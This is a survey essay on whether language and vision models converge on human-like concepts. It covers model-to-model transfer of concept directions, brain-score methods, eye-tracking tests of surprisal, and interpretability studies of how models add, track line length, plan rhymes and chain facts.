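Herbst and colleagues also provide more useful comparisons than the theoretical maximum of 1. With good captions, separately trained image and language models scored above 0.3. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data reached about 0.5, and CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, scored lower than the separate models. Compared with these results, 0.3 is substantial. But all these scores come from sets of 1,024 items, so they help support the trend but don't explain why scores fall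 in larger collections.

### Moving "elephant" from one model to another

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, intervened on the models instead of only comparing similarities. For each word, they calculated the direction in a network's internal activity that most increases the network's tendency to produce that word. They then looked for a rotation that would match one model's arrangement of directions to another's without stretching it.

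They fitted one such rotation on 1,446 words, excluding the test objects. They took the difference between the representations of "elephant" and "dog" in Llama 3.1 8B, a text-only model, rotated it, and added it to the activity of Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, as it processed a photograph of a dog. Qwen3-VL then answered that the picture showed an elephant. When a picture had one dog on the left and another on the right, changing the activity for one side changed only that side's answer in 92% of tests. These tests also covered other objects and three other language models. A rotation fitted on mismatched words never worked.

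This is much stronger evidence of a shared structure than a similarity score, because the direction from one model has a specific, predictable effect in the other. But Qwen3-VL has learned from text as well as images, which may be why its directions for words resemble those of a language model. Murphy and Brostow therefore tried 19 image classifiers trained without text. Directions still carried over both ways, but with only 20–23% of the effect of the receiving model's own directions. About two thirds of that effect also applied to closely related categories, so much of what carried over was again coarse.

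Even these classifiers had learned from people, who chose the 1,000 categories and labelled the photographs. Image models trained without labels didn't show this kind of agreement with language models, although their internal activity showed some similarity. Human categories may therefore explain much of the agreement that the Platonic hypothesis attributes to the world.

### An agent that learned words by acting

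Photographs and text are both records that someone else made. In *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, Milano and Nolfi (2026) trained a network to act, moving a simulated agent around a small grid to follow instructions such as "go to the red ball". Every word started with the same representation, so the network learned to tell words apart only by learning which of six actions to take. They then compared its representations of 108 instructions with those in other models.

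With 15 neighbours, the action model scored about 0.7 against three large language models, compared with 0.13 for random representations. The language models scored 0.83 to 0.93 against one another. Milano and Nolfi take this as evidence that meaning may be organised similarly whether a system learns it from language, vision or action. If so, that would count against the strong thesis that a system needs a body to have human-like concepts.

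The scores for shorter lists suggest that the models may agree only on how to group instructions by colour or by command phrase. The instructions combine six command phrases, three kinds of object and six colours, so each colour appears in 18 instructions, as does each phrase. If two models agreed only on one of these groupings, each would rank the 17 other members of an instruction's group as its nearest neighbours, but the two orders would be unrelated. On average, the models would then share k/17 of their k nearest neighbours.

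| Neighbours counted (k) | Expected from one shared grouping | Action model and Llama | Random representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| 15 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.13 |

The real scores rise in almost the same way and never exceed those expected from one shared grouping. Sorting the instructions by colour or by phrase could therefore account for the whole result, though the calculation doesn't prove that the models grouped them this way. Milano and Nolfi acknowledge that the instructions and the environment were very simple.

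The agent's experience was also very unlike a child's. It learned by imitating recordings of a program that could already follow the instructions, and it never had to lift a weight or meet a need. The study therefore shows that learning to act needn't produce completely different representations of simple commands. It doesn't test whether having a body changes concepts such as "heavy" or "cold", the concepts the weak thesis is about.

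### Similar representations, different reasoning?

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, asked whether models with similar representations also reason alike. They gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness to 16 language models from eight families. They divided each model's layers at the point where a simple probe could first predict better than chance whether the model would get the answer right. The average similarity between the models' representations, on the CKA measure, fell from 0.875 in the layers before that point to 0.274 in the layers after it.

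Models were also slightly more alike on problems that most of them failed (0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830). Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct procedures, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways, whereas models can answer questions about science or everyday life in many good ways. They present this as a guess that needs further testing.

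The large drop doesn't establish that the models reason differently. Later layers prepare the output, so they may differ because each model has its own vocabulary and way of encoding the next token. Murphy and Brostow compared how internal activity affects the output and found the opposite pattern, with the arrangement of word directions becoming more similar in later layers across language models from different families (CKA rose from 0.50 to 0.78). Usama and Chang also measured activity at the last token of the problem, before the model had written anything, so they missed any reasoning a model does in writing.

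Their control with untrained networks matters more for the convergence argument. Networks with random parameters had an average similarity of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones, so much of the similarity between language models may come from their common design. Training seems to have made these models less alike overall, even if it also gave them some structure in common. This doesn't invalidate the results for pictures and captions, where shuffling the pairs provides a separate check. But a high raw score between two language models is very weak evidence of convergence without a comparison to untrained networks.

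### Agreement among models and agreement with people

Two models can agree and still differ from people in the same way, as Chlapanis and colleagues found with abstract nouns. How strongly agreement among models suggests that their concepts are human-like depends on why they agree. People learn from the same world as the models, so they should represent it similarly if the agreement comes from the structure of the world. There is much less reason to expect this if the agreement comes from the design of the networks.

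A third possible cause is the data. People decided what to photograph, which categories to label and what to mention in a caption, so models may agree with one another because they have all learned from human choices. This would still make their concepts more human-like, but it wouldn't show that any capable mind would arrive at them. Huh and colleagues raise a similar worry about developers, who often try to make AI imitate human reasoning and may cause convergence that way. To separate these causes, researchers could train networks of very different designs on recordings that nobody had selected or labelled, such as footage from cameras attached to wild animals. They could then compare the results with people's judgements of similarity.

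Even if models agree mainly because they learn about the same world, we should expect them to agree more about some concepts than others. Trees look and behave much the same to anyone who studies them, but justice and hunger also depend on what people need and how they live together. This loosely fits the finding that the models give more human-like clues for concrete words than for abstract ones.

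## Does matching brain activity show that a model thinks like a brain?

Ratings and choices show what people report about their concepts, but not the brain activity behind those reports. Brain recordings allow a more direct comparison with models. Since about 2021, many studies have found that activity inside language models can predict activity in the brains of people reading or hearing the same text. Some researchers concluded that models and brains process language in similar ways, but a model may be able to predict brain activity well with much less similarity than that.

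### Predicting a brain from a model

Most of these studies use what neuroscientists call an encoding model. Volunteers listen to a story in a scanner that uses functional MRI (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of the brain, called voxels. The researchers give a language model the same story and record its internal activity for each stretch of text. For each voxel, a program then looks for the weights that best turn the model's activity into the voxel's response:

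predicted response = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here the x's are the values in the model's internal pattern and the w's are the weights. Blood oxygen changes a few seconds after the neurons become active, so the program also uses delayed copies of the x's. It uses some stories to find the weights and others to test them. The correlation between predicted and actual responses to the new stories is the model's "brain score". *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies, 22 of which used this method.

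Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) and Goldstein and colleagues (2022) took the match between models and brains as evidence that the brain also works by predicting upcoming words. Caucheteux and King were more cautious in their 2022 paper, *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*.

A model can get a good brain score without sharing any process with the brain. Suppose a voxel responds whenever the story mentions a person. The language model probably represents people too, because this helps it predict whether the next pronoun is "she" or "it". The program gives that part of the model's activity a large weight, which raises the score. But the brain may use this information to imagine what the person feels, while the model uses it to choose a pronoun. Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth proposed a similar explanation in 2024, that models fit brain data because they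 have learned generally useful features. Antonello (2026), in *Language Models*, adds that encoding methods are correlational and can't establish causes on their own.

*Monkey See, Model Knew* compared how well vision models, language models and combined models predicted activity in the visual areas of four people and six macaques looking at the same 1,000 captioned photographs. The results were very similar in both species. Since macaques have no language, a language model's success in predicting human visual activity doesn't show that language has shaped human vision. *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations* (Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki, 2026) cites studies in which untrained networks predicted brain activity well, and others in which shuffling the words of each sentence reduced prediction scores only modestly.

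Still, some of the match seems to come from what models learn about language. López-Cardona and colleagues describe a study in which the match in language areas persisted after researchers controlled for individual words and for how well the model predicted the next word. In another study, models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a person growing up, matched the brain almost as well as models trained on billions. The reviewers think the evidence supports extending the Platonic hypothesis to brains, but the findings they review on model size are mixed. Larger models often score higher, but they also give the program more variables to combine, and in one study the larger models' advantage shrank or reversed after researchers corrected for this.

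### Predicting a model from a brain

A brain score also leaves out anything in the model that the brain lacks. Suppose one neuron responds to an animal's size and another to its size plus its furriness, while a vision model has units for size, furriness and background texture. The model's units can predict both neurons perfectly, so the model gets a perfect score. But the neurons can predict only the size and furriness units, because neither neuron responds to the background.

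Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar ran this reverse test in a study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), they used 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, such as bears, chairs and faces, and another 300 that showed the objects as outlines, drawings or other altered forms. The vision models predicted the activity of the recorded neurons fairly well, but the neurons predicted many of the models' features less well. The researchers didn't find this asymmetry when they compared two brains.

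The comparison between brains matters because researchers can record only a small sample of neurons and might have missed the ones that respond to background texture. Recordings from a second brain are limited too, so a small sample alone probably doesn't explain the asymmetry. Muzellec and Kar also found that the features models share with the brain predict human behaviour better than the models' other features do. So for anyone using a vision model to predict what people will do, knowing which features produced a high brain score is more useful than the score itself.

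How a model is trained can change the size of the asymmetry. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, added a training penalty that pushed most of the variation in an image model's activity into fewer dimensions. Macaque neurons could then explain up to 29% of the variation in the model's units, compared with 12% before, but the model became somewhat worse at predicting the neurons. The higher reverse score doesn't necessarily mean that the model sees more like a monkey, because a model that represents fewer independent features has fewer that the neurons could fail to explain.

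*Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) proposes a stricter standard. Researchers would first identify the kind of mathematical conversion needed to map one animal's brain responses onto another's. They would then allow only that kind between model and brain, in both directions, and test whether the model matches an animal's responses as well as another typical animal does.

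### Removing the most brain-like parts

*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka et al., 2026) tested whether the attention heads that most resemble the brain are also the ones a language model needs. Attention heads are the components of a transformer that select which earlier tokens to draw information from, and a large model has thousands of them.

People completed a pattern by looking at seven icons, arranged as AAABAAA, for example, and choosing the eighth, which here is B. The models got a version in words, such as "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", after three solved examples. The human data came from an earlier experiment that recorded EEG, the electrical activity at the scalp, while tracking people's eyes. The researchers took the signal from the front of the head in the 600 milliseconds after the eyes settled on an icon, and used it to build a table showing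 how similar the activity was for each of the 28 pairs of the eight patterns. They built the same kind of table for every attention head in the models. A head's brain score measured how closely its table matched the human one.

The researchers found function-vector heads without using brain data. First they scrambled the pattern in the prompt so that the model could no longer work out the answer. Then they replaced one head's output with the output it had produced for an intact prompt. If this made the right answer more likely, the head must have carried information that helps produce it. The heads with the largest effects are the function-vector heads. A third group, concept-vector heads, represent the same pattern similarly whether it appears in English words, German words or symbols.

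In 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, the researchers then switched off heads in order of each score and compared the damage with that from switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads.

| Heads removed first | Largest average loss of accuracy beyond random removal | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Function-vector heads | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Concept-vector heads | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
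| Most brain-like heads | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

Function-vector heads predictably came first, since the researchers had selected them for their effect on the answer. A more informative measure is the correlation, across all the heads in a model, between a head's brain score and its effect on the answer. It averaged only 0.017. But the brain-like heads did contribute something, because removing them did more damage than removing random heads in 15 of the 17 models.

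Some of the brain-like heads in the first model tested, Llama-3.1-70B, attended mainly to the symbol that appears only once, such as the B in AAABAAA. Pinier and colleagues call these novelty heads. In all 17 models, such heads attended to the places where people tended to look, but removing them reduced accuracy less on average than removing random heads. Removing 800 novelty heads from Llama-3.1-70B lowered its accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%, whereas removing 800 random heads typically brought it below 50%. So a head can attend to the same places as people even when the model makes little use of the head's output. The match with people's gaze is also hard to interpret, because in five of the eight patterns the symbol that appears only once is the answer.

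The study used a single brain signal, averaged over participants, which may reflect how people inspected the icons as well as how they reasoned about them. Other brain measurements might identify more important heads. Pinier and colleagues also mention a study in which models trained to match brain activity poorly became worse at other tasks, a finding they say need not conflict with their own. Brain-like activity could matter to a model as a whole even if brain scores are a poor way to find the heads that solve a particular puzzle.

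### Who did what to whom

"The cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment" use the same words to describe different events. Most sentences in ordinary stories differ in both words and structure, so a model can predict brain activity fairly well just by representing the words. To separate the effects of words and structure, Fodor and colleagues wrote 108 sentences in six groups. Sentences within a group share most of their vocabulary, and many pairs swap who did what to whom. Thirty people read the sentences in a scanner.

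The researchers compared similarity tables for the brain's language areas with tables for eight transformers and several other kinds of model. Over all pairs of sentences, every main type of model matched the brain to some extent. Within the groups, the results were very different:

| Model | Correlation with language areas, pairs within a group |
|---|---|
| Average of the word meanings, ignoring order | −0.204 |
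| Average result for five transformers | −0.045 |
| Word meanings sorted by role (who acted, on what, and so on) | 0.070 |

A negative correlation means that the pairs a model represents as more alike tend to be those the brain represents as less alike. The transformers did better than a model that ignores word order, but worse than one that labels each participant's role.

One reason for caution about this result is that people's own ratings of how similar the sentences were also had almost no correlation with the brain data. Fodor and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the raters compared sentences side by side, while the people in the scanner read them one at a time. Even so, it is hard to count a mismatch with the brain data against a model when human judgements of meaning don't match the data either.

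The other reason is that the transformers' tables came from sentence embeddings, which compress each sentence into one list of numbers, in several cases by averaging over its tokens. Most of these models are also old. When the researchers asked GPT-4 how similar two sentences were, its answers for pairs within a group correlated with people's ratings at 0.838, versus 0.661 for the transformers' embeddings. They also used GPT-4 to label the roles for the model that matched the brain best. So GPT-4 can identify who did what to whom, as Fodor and colleagues accept. Their evidence concerns how transformers represent sentences by default, and resembles the earlier finding that models can say that justice stirs emotion but don't mention it unless prompted.

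### Reading ahead and going back

Eye tracking is cheaper than brain imaging and also gives evidence about how people process a sentence as they read it. In *The hiker found the dog was a delightful companion*, most readers first assume that the hiker found a dog, and have to revise that reading at "was". Adding "that" after "found" removes the problem. According to surprisal theory, the extra difficulty at "was" depends entirely on how improbable the word is given the words before it. A word's surprisal is −log p, where p is that probability. This is the same quantity as a language model's pre-training loss on the word, so researchers can use language models to calculate surprisal.

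Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, recorded 368 people reading such sentences and obtained 409 sets of surprisal estimates from language models. They used ordinary sentences from news and novels to work out how surprisal relates to reading behaviour, then predicted how much harder the ambiguous sentences would be than the clear versions. These are the averages for three kinds of misleading sentence, at the word that reveals the right reading:

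| Extra difficulty in the ambiguous version | Readers | Largest model prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the word before moving forward | 17 ms | 12 ms |
| Rate of looking back at earlier words | 92% higher | 8% higher |
| Time on the word and rereading, when the reader looks back | 313 ms | 29 ms |

The models predict the first of these well, given the uncertainty in the human figure, but miss most of the other two. Better probability estimates are unlikely to fix this. The extra rereading time was even longer at the next word, and Timkey and colleagues calculate that explaining it would take a surprisal difference of about 34 bits, even on generous assumptions. The word would have to be about 17 billion times less likely in the ambiguous version. The model they used for this calculation gave no single word in the test sentences a surprisal above 25 bits.

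Timkey and colleagues think people reread because of a separate process, in which they notice that they have misunderstood the sentence and correct the mistake. A transformer doesn't need to look back, because every earlier token remains available at each step. But this difference doesn't seem to explain the gap, since models with simulated memory limits did no better. The study used only the probabilities that models assign to words, so it doesn't rule out some form of correction in their internal activity. It does show that a model can predict words at least as well as people do without reproducing how they read.

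Larger models predict text better but fit the readers worse. The same happens with ordinary texts, and *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) found that this isn't because the models had seen those texts in training. A likely reason is that large models can predict names and facts that surprise most readers. The models in the eye-tracking study had at most 12 billion parameters, so if this trend holds, the leading models would probably be even worse guides to where readers slow down.

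### Do models divide up their work as brains do?

The human brain uses largely separate networks for language, formal reasoning (such as mathematics and code), reasoning about other people's minds and reasoning about physical objects. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar division in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They assembled 46 tasks that fall into these four groups, which they took from earlier neuroscience, and didn't use brain recordings.

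Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The researchers estimated how much each artificial neuron contributed to the difference between the two answers, then selected the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. Two tasks from the same group shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different groups. Random selections would share at most about 0.1%, so even tasks from different groups overlapped more than expected by chance. A program that sorted the tasks by their shared neurons, without knowing the groups, largely reconstructed the four human categories.

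Han and colleagues then disrupted the neurons selected for one task and tested the model on another. Accuracy fell by 25.9 points on average when the tasks belonged to the same group and by 2.5 points when they didn't. Disrupting the language neurons introduced grammatical errors but left reasoning largely intact, much as people with severe aphasia can still do algebra.

This is some of the best evidence that models and brains resemble each other internally, because it rests on what the neurons do as well as on correlations. GPT-2, which represents words for feelings and materials but can't solve the reasoning tasks, separated only language from everything else. This suggests that the model isn't just grouping tasks by subject, even though social problems mention feelings and physical ones mention materials. The result is also relevant to the theory that brains have specialised networks because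 using few neurons for each task saves energy. Saving energy can't be the only cause of specialisation, because the model specialised even though training doesn't penalise it for using more neurons.

Specialisation is a resemblance in organisation, though, not in method. Finding that addition and logic share neurons doesn't reveal how the model adds.

In *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026) used prompts or fine-tuning to turn three language models into "experts" on six domains, including numbers, space and social life. They then ranked the experts by how well each predicted recorded activity in the brain region associated with each domain. If specialisation made no difference, the expert matching a region's domain would rank 3.5 out of 6 on average. Its average rank was better than that in all 18 combinations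 of model, method and dataset, and significantly better in 12. Making a model an expert on zebra stripes or training it on pirate English had no comparable effect.

However, the improvement was small. The experts beat the chance rank by 0.55 places on average, compared with 0.31 for experts with shuffled labels after the researchers tuned the settings in the same way. Specialising a model also barely changed its overall brain score, so a single score for the whole brain can hide differences between regions.

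Giving network units and brain regions the same label can also be misleading. Some units in image networks respond mainly to one category, such as faces, and so do some regions of the human brain. But *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* reports that these units are neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting activity in the corresponding brain regions. Researchers can remove a network's face units and still predict activity in the brain's face area from the remaining units.

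## By what internal steps do models solve problems?

Researchers study how a model gets from a question to its answer by tracing information through the network, changing it at intermediate points and checking whether the answer changes as expected. Small sums are a good starting point because most people can say how they would do one.

### Adding 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a stand-in for part of the network out of 30 million features, similar to those a sparse autoencoder finds. For a given prompt, they graphed which features raised or lowered the activity of others. The graph describes the stand-in, so they tested its main predictions by changing the same features in Haiku itself.

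For 36 + 59, the graph splits into two paths. On one, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. On the other, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95. The rough estimate is off by 3, but 95 is still the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

At school, people learn to add 6 and 9, write down the 5, carry the 1, and then add 3, 5 and 1. Haiku's last-digit path is much like the first step, and Lindsey and colleagues note that the model has memorised the one-digit sums, as many people have. But their diagram shows no step that carries a 1 to the tens column. The tens digit comes from a rough estimate made in parallel. When asked how it got the answer, Haiku nevertheless described carrying the 1. People also estimate, and someone checking a bill might think "a bit over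 90, and it ends in 5". Each part of Haiku's method is therefore familiar, though few people would normally add this way.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no explicit sum. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Haiku had to predict the year of publication. Each volume's year is 1959 plus its volume number, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding 9 and 9, Haiku predicted 1998 instead. This is good evidence that the feature does what its label suggests, and that Haiku wasn't just reciting a memorised answer.

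### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They gave three open models with 6 to 8 billion parameters every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%. The researchers found that they could describe the internal pattern for a number *a* quite well with a formula:

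helix(a) = C × B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

B(a) contains nine numbers, and C is a table of weights that turns them into the thousands of values in the model's internal pattern. As *a* increases, the first entry of B(a) rises steadily, while each cosine and sine pair moves around a circle, completing a turn each time *a* grows by 2, 5, 10 or 100, depending on the pair. If there were only one circle, B(a) would trace a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase.

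A model can add numbers in this form by adding their angles, much as we find the time four hours after ten by moving a clock hand. Here is 36 + 59 on each circle:

| Period T | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Angle for the sum | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | An odd number |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | A multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | A number ending in 5 |
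| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

The other rows are still useful because neighbouring numbers on the last row's circle are only 3.6° apart. An error of 10° would turn 95 into about 92 or 98. On the circle with period 10, neighbours are 36° apart, so the same error would still leave 5 as the closest digit. The large circle can therefore give the rough size of the sum while the small ones determine its last digit, a split similar to the one in Haiku.

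GPT-J appears to use the helix when it adds. Kantamneni and Tegmark gave the model a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced its internal activity for that number with its activity for the right one. At the most effective layer, this raised the model's score for the right answer by 8.34 on average. Inserting only the nine-number helix version of that activity raised the score by 7.21, compared with 3.09 for a polynomial curve. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect.

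It's less certain that the model adds by rotation. The researchers found that middle layers build a helix for a + b and later layers read the answer from it, but they couldn't isolate the step that combines the helices for a and b. They suspect the model uses an identity such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. The helix also explained less of the activity behind some other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, and seemed less important in Llama than in the other two models.

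The helix is close to ordinary decimal notation, even though adding by trigonometry sounds alien. As we count upwards, the last digit repeats every 10 numbers and the tens digit every 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark make this comparison too, describing decimal digits as a kind of generalised helix.

### Six months after August

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out the month six months after August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then converting 14 into February. It does this even though it represents the months in a circle, where it could get the answer by moving six places around. It uses the same 28 neurons in one layer for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

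The researchers tested this by copying activity between prompts. When they copied the relevant activity from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model answered "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. When they copied activity from the August question into an addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14. The circle of months was missing where the model combined the two inputs and appeared there only a few layers later. For "twenty months after October", the model could correctly compute the sum, 30, and still name the wrong month.

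People who think of August as the eighth month might do much the same, although they would probably subtract 12 before naming the answer. But a researcher who compared only the similarity structures would find the months arranged in a circle and could easily infer the wrong procedure.

Another way to compare methods is to test the model on longer numbers. Someone who has learned to add in columns can use the same steps for three digits or thirty, with only occasional mistakes. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports that a model's accuracy collapsed on sums with more digits than it had trained on, even after its internal representation of numbers improved. This fits the view of Nikankin and colleagues, whom the paper cites, that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general procedure.

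Other evidence looks more like the column addition taught in school. *Close enough?* (2026) describes work by Baeumel and colleagues, who found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in models that receive a three-digit number as a single token. Models may well differ in how they add, or combine several methods. They can also work around the limits of a single pass by writing out each column or running a program.

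### Finding the end of a line

Unlike a person writing a birthday card, a language model can't see how much space is left on a line, and its tokens don't come labelled with their lengths. Yet a lot of its training text, such as old emails and court rulings, has lines of a fixed maximum width, and the model has to predict where they break. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku text wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model was predicting the breaks in the right places with high probability.

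It does this in several steps:

1. Attention heads in the first layers estimate how many characters have appeared since the last line break. They start from the number of tokens, at about four characters each, and adjust for longer or shorter ones.
2. Other attention heads compare this count with the width of earlier lines to estimate how much room is left. A single head would confuse 5 remaining characters with 17, so several heads cover different ranges.
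3. The model compares the remaining room with the length of the word it expects next, and starts a new line if the word won't fit.

In one example, the lines were at most 50 characters wide and the current one had reached 42. The next word, "aluminum", needed ten characters including a space and a full stop, so the model predicted a line break.

The character count lies along a curve in six dimensions of the model's activity. When Gurnee and colleagues removed these dimensions, the model's predictions got much worse only where the next token was a line break. Inserting the pattern for a different count changed whether the model broke the line. The researchers also created a kind of visual illusion by adding the characters "@@", which often mark a position in records of code changes, to ordinary prose. This drew the attention of some of the counting heads away from the start of the line, and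 the model became much less likely to predict the break. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

Gurnee and colleagues compare these mechanisms with place cells, which are neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location, and with boundary cells, which fire when it is a particular distance from a wall. They found ten features that each respond to a range of positions in the line, and others that respond to the distance from its end. The ranges overlap and get wider at higher counts, as they do when animals represent numbers. The similarity probably arises because both systems have to represent many positions precisely with limited resources, and overlapping ranges do this efficiently.

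But a place cell is a physical neuron, whereas the ten features come from an analysis tool that breaks a continuous curve into pieces. An animal also finds its position by moving and sensing its surroundings, while Haiku adds up token lengths. Models also don't represent every kind of position this way. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar) tested three open models on bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers. The pattern resembling place cells appeared only for tasks where the model could work out the quantity locally from the tokens. Other tasks produced representations with more dimensions or no coherent shape.

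### Planning a rhyme

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before the second line, although a model that chooses one token at a time could reach the end of that line before looking for a rhyme.

Several interventions suggest that the model was planning. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the earlier words to fit. In 25 other poems, they inserted a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the line ended with the inserted word 70% of the time. However, they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tool missed some or because the model doesn't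 always plan.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that reading a future word from a model's activity doesn't show that the model is planning. A probe could easily predict the next terms of 0, 2, 4, 6, but continuing the series needs no plan. They define a model as planning only if its internal representation of a word causes the model to produce that word later and to choose earlier words that fit it.

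Researchers tested whether Qwen-3 models plan words ahead, using prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "an" because "accountant" comes next. Switching off the features for "accountant" made "an" less likely, and strengthening them helped models that had chosen "a" to choose "an" instead. Only models with at least 14 billion parameters consistently got the article right. When writing couplets, the larger Qwen models rhymed more than half the time, but the researchers found no sign that a planned rhyme shaped the rest of the line.

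Other open models vary too. In *What's the plan?* (2026), researchers could change the rhyme by intervening at the line break in Gemma 2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that probes at the line break found clearer information about the coming rhyme in larger Gemma 3 models, across sizes from 1 to 27 billion parameters. Probe results are weaker evidence than interventions, but these fit the view that larger models plan more.

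Human poets often choose a rhyme first and write towards it, so this is one of the closer similarities between how models and people work. Unlike a poet, who can go back and replace "grab it" when stuck, a model can't change tokens it has already produced, although it can write a draft and then a revised version.

### Chaining two facts

To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", people recall that Dallas is in Texas, then that the capital of Texas is Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found both steps in Haiku, along with a shortcut that links Dallas to Austin more directly. When they replaced the features for Texas with features for California taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin couldn't produce this answer, so the later step must use whichever state is represented at that point.

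Success on one famous city doesn't show that models can generally combine facts this way. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, pre-trained on a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years, stated that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years would score 33.3%. The best models reached about 50%, but most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text.

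*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises earlier work in which models could recall two facts separately but failed to combine them. Sometimes a model identified the linking item, such as Texas, but its later layers didn't use it, possibly because information moves through the layers in only one direction. If the model identifies Texas after the layers that store state capitals, it can't go back to them before producing the next token.

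Even when a model answers correctly, it may not work through the steps in the expected order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) examined questions that Llama 3 had answered correctly. For questions with three links, researchers could read the final answer from the last token's activity by about layer 5 on average, but the two intermediate items only by about layers 15 and 18. These readings suggest that the sequence from Dallas to Texas to Austin may be unusual, though they don't prove that the model skipped the intermediate steps.

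All these tests concern what a model can do before it writes its answer. A model that first writes "Dallas is in Texas" can read "Texas" as new input and start again from the first layer, much as a person might use a note.

### Architecture, data or the lack of a body?

The helix is a good case for separating these causes because researchers can vary them one at a time. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found traces of the periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, and even in a simple count of how often each number occurs in text. But only some networks arranged numbers so that a simple probe could read the last digit.

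The researchers trained models with about 300 million parameters and scored these probes from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect accuracy. A transformer scored 85 on last digits, while an LSTM, an older type of network, scored near 0 after training on the same text. Breaking the link between particular numbers and the text around them lowered the transformer's score to 29. When the researchers trained transformers only on sums, the periods depended on the number system. For example, sums in base 15 produced periods of 3, 5 and 15. How the text was split into tokens also affected the results.

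Architecture therefore affects whether a network develops a usable form of the structure, and the data determine its periods. Fu and colleagues found the usable structure in models with up to 671 billion parameters, but the largest models may not add the way GPT-J does.

Architecture also helps explain why Haiku uses a lookup table. A simple artificial neuron adds up a contribution from each input and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Suppose a neuron is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The pairs 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 involve the same four contributions, so at least one of their totals must also pass the threshold. No such neuron can be active for every pair that adds up to 5 and for no other pair, so the network needs an intermediate step. Running the two paths side by side also suits a transformer, which processes many features at once in each layer. People can keep only a few things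 in mind at once, so it makes sense for them to work through the columns in order.

The lack of a body seems to explain less of the difference in arithmetic. Children often learn to add by counting on their fingers, which models can't do, but most adults no longer need to. People probably count in tens because they have ten fingers, so the models' periods of 2, 5 and 10 may be an indirect effect of the human body. For line breaks, the important difference is vision, because people see the page while the model receives only tokens. A model that received an image of the page might not need to count. None of these experiments compared otherwise identical networks with and without a body, so they can't rule out a larger effect of having one.

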